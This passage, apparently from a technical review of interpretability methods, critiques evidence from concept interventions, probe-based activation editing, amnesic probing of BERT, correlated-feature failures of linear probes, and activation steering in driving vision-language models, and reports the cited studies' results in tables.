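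### Why a successful correction proves less than it seems to

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the benefit of corrections into a number, which they call intervenability:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L_Y\big(f(\hat c),\,y\big) - L_Y\big(f(c'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat c$ are the predicted concepts and $c'$ the edited ones. The first term is the loss before the intervention and the second is the loss after it, so a larger number means the edits help more.

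If the edit replaces every concept with its true value, the second term doesn't depend on the concept predictor *g*, while the first term grows as *g* gets worse. Replacing the concept neurons of an independently trained CBM with random number generators would make its species accuracy collapse, and correcting all the concepts would fully restore it. The model would look more intervenable than a good CBM even though its concept neurons were useless. A large gain therefore shows that *f* uses true concept values sensibly, but it doesn't show that the "black wing" neuron detects black wings.

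The order of the corrections can also affect the result. Penaloza and colleagues corrected the concepts with the highest uncertainty first, according to each model's own estimates. One model may then improve faster than another because its uncertainty estimates are better at identifying its mistakes, rather than because its answer depends more on each concept.

Setting concepts to deliberately wrong values also tests whether a model uses them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applied both correct and incorrect interventions on CUB. Models whose answers depend on the concepts should gain more from correct values and lose more from incorrect ones. LDCBM, which is intended to leave fewer ways to bypass the concept values, gained nearly as much from correct values as an ordinary CBM, while a CEM gained less. The CEM's smaller gain makes sense because, even when a concept's probability is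 set to 1, the model passes on a vector that can carry other information about the bird.

Incorrect interventions also hurt LDCBM more. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* takes this as evidence against the alternative explanation that LDCBM's bottleneck has more capacity. The paper describes the result as responsiveness, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

### Editing a network through a probe

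The same test is harder for a probe. Because the network doesn't use the probe's output, the researcher has to change the activations instead. Koh and colleagues point out that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change the activations for one concept without affecting others.

Laguna and colleagues propose a method. They train a probe *q* on a small set of images with concept labels, then look for new activations $z'$ that are close to the original *z* but make the probe output the desired concepts $c'$:

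$$\arg\min_{z'}\; \lambda\,L_C\big(q(z'),\,c'\big) + d(z, z').$$

The distance *d* is usually Euclidean, and λ sets the weight on matching the desired concepts. The rest of the network then computes its answer from $z'$.

For a single linear probe with weights *v*, the shortest change that raises its raw score by Δ is a step along *v*:

$$z' = z + \Delta\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

The score of another probe with weights *u* then changes by $\Delta\,(u\cdot v)/\lVert v\rVert^2$. The "sink" and "toilet" directions mentioned at the start had a cosine similarity of 0.44. If the two weight vectors are equally long, raising the "sink" score by 5 also raises the "toilet" score by 2.2, and either increase could explain a change in the model's answer. Editing with both probes together can keep the "toilet" score fixed, but it can't prevent changes in properties that nobody labelled.

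Laguna and colleagues used this method to compare edited networks with CBMs. They found that entering correct concepts improved the predictions of ordinary pretrained networks, and that it helped considerably more after they fine-tuned the networks to respond to such edits. On chest x-rays, with findings from radiologists' reports as the concepts, correcting the concepts improved the fine-tuned networks' predictions more than it improved those of CBMs.

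The fine-tuned result shows that corrections can be useful without a bottleneck. It is poor evidence about the original network, though, because fine-tuning trained the later layers to use the probe's directions, which they may not have used before. The measure also has the weakness described above, since a model that starts with a higher loss has more room to reduce it.

### Removing what the probe found

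A researcher can also erase a concept from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Their procedure repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier used. For one direction *v*, this means replacing *z* with $z - \frac{v\cdot z}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$, so that every input gets the same value along *v*.

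They stopped when a new classifier was at most about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from what was left.

Removing any direction may hurt the model's predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the experiment below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

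| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
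| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show that a probe can detect something the rest of the model doesn't need. The probes detected phrase boundaries well above the baseline, yet removing the boundaries didn't lower the model's accuracy. This applies only to the last layer with the word visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did.

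Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removing a property. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a model may not use a property even when a probe predicts it accurately.

The first row is much less informative. BERT has 768 activations per word at this layer, and removing up to 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, as the random removal shows. As a second check, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

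Removing a property from an earlier layer may not remove it from later ones. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers had recovered most of it from information that a linear classifier couldn't extract.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiments in the first three rows with more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other words to the average activation of words with that label. LEACE is a related method that provably removes all linear information about the labels. The table gives word accuracy after removal, with the result of removing random directions in brackets.

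| Removal method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses either property. The newer methods do show an effect specific to the removed property, but it is far smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's score by 85 points with the original method and by between 7 and 15 with the others. The removal method can therefore largely determine how much a model seems to depend on a concept.

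### Probes that pick up correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may put weight on other features even when the concept's own features predict every label correctly. Removing the probe's direction then damages those other features.

Suppose a network recognises birds of prey by the shape of their beaks alone. It has one activation for the beak, positive for a hooked one, and another for the wings, positive for black ones. Someone trains a "black wing" probe on four photographs:

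| Photograph | Wing activation | Beak activation | Black wings? | Bird of prey? | Beak activation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 | no | no | 0 |
| C | 3 | −1 | yes | no | −2 |
| D | −3 | 1 | no | yes | 2 |

The wing activation alone gives the right label for all four photographs, and the beak activation is uncorrelated with black wings. A probe that used only the wings would leave A and B at a distance of 1 from its decision boundary, whereas one that weighted the two activations equally would leave all four photographs 1.41 away. Many linear classifiers, including support vector machines, are trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough. A probe trained in either way therefore uses the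 beak activation, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

Removing the probe's direction replaces the beak activation with half the difference between beak and wing, so the network can no longer classify A and B. In amnesic probing, this loss of accuracy would count as evidence that the network had relied on wing colour, even though it never did.

Giving the true labels back would not expose the mistake here, because a classifier retrained with the "black wing" label and the damaged beak activation can again sort all four photographs correctly. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Restored performance shows that the property's labels can make up for the damage, but other information may also have been lost.

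Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on text. They trained classifiers not to use a concept by giving them only examples with one value of that concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words like "never". They then applied the removal method of Elazar and colleagues. Since the classifier didn't use negation, removing negation shouldn't have changed its accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for removal.

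Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed on 80% of the examples, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round of removal. By then, the method had made the classifier more dependent on the concept: changing the concept in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

Mean projection would avoid the mistake in the four photographs, because birds with and without black wings have the same average beak activation. It would not help if hooked beaks and black wings usually occurred together, because the beak activation would then carry linear information about black wings. A method that erases all such information has to change the beak activation. The BERT results have the same problem. A word's identity largely determines its part of speech, so removing part of speech also removes some of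 what identifies the word.

### Steering models that describe traffic

Images that differ in only one concept reduce the problem of correlated features. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made such images with a driving simulator in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, for instance the same street with and without a pedestrian. They fitted linear probes to the activations of five small models that answer questions about images, and to those of a second training version of one of the models.

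They then asked each model to describe an image, added a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations, and asked again. They tried five strengths per image and counted an attempt as a success if at least one strength changed the concept as intended while keeping the rest of the description accurate. They left out images whose first description didn't mention the concept.

| Concept | Success rate, other models | DriveFusionQA |
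|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 94–100% | 40 of 40 |
| Traffic barrel present | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Number of pedestrians | 74–98% | 3 of 38 |
| Number of barrels | 43–71% | 0 of 5 |
| Which blinker is on | 77–100% | 15 of 17 |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 88–100% | 45 of 45 |

DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, is the clearest case of an accurate probe whose direction has little influence on the output. A probe on its last layer counted the pedestrians correctly 82% of the time at the shortest distance, where guessing would give 20%, and the model did about as well when asked. But steering along the probe's direction changed the number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 descriptions. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakened the link between this direction and the output. They didn't search for the best layer or way to steer, so the model may use the information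 elsewhere.

The high success rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because steering shows that a model responds when someone pushes its activations along a direction, not that it relies on that direction for ordinary images. In some published examples, other details changed too. One model's output changed from a single traffic barrel to a pair of traffic cones, and another's changed from a stop sign to a yield sign.

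When asked which blinker was on, InternVL3.5 was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although a probe on its last layer was right 99.9% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction still switched the blinker in 26 of 31 descriptions. The direction may influence the output when amplified, even though the model doesn't normally use it. But if the model was only guessing between left and right, almost any disturbance might flip its answer in at least one of five attempts. A comparison with random directions would show how many of the 26 changes required the probe's direction, but Theodoridis and colleagues don't describe one.
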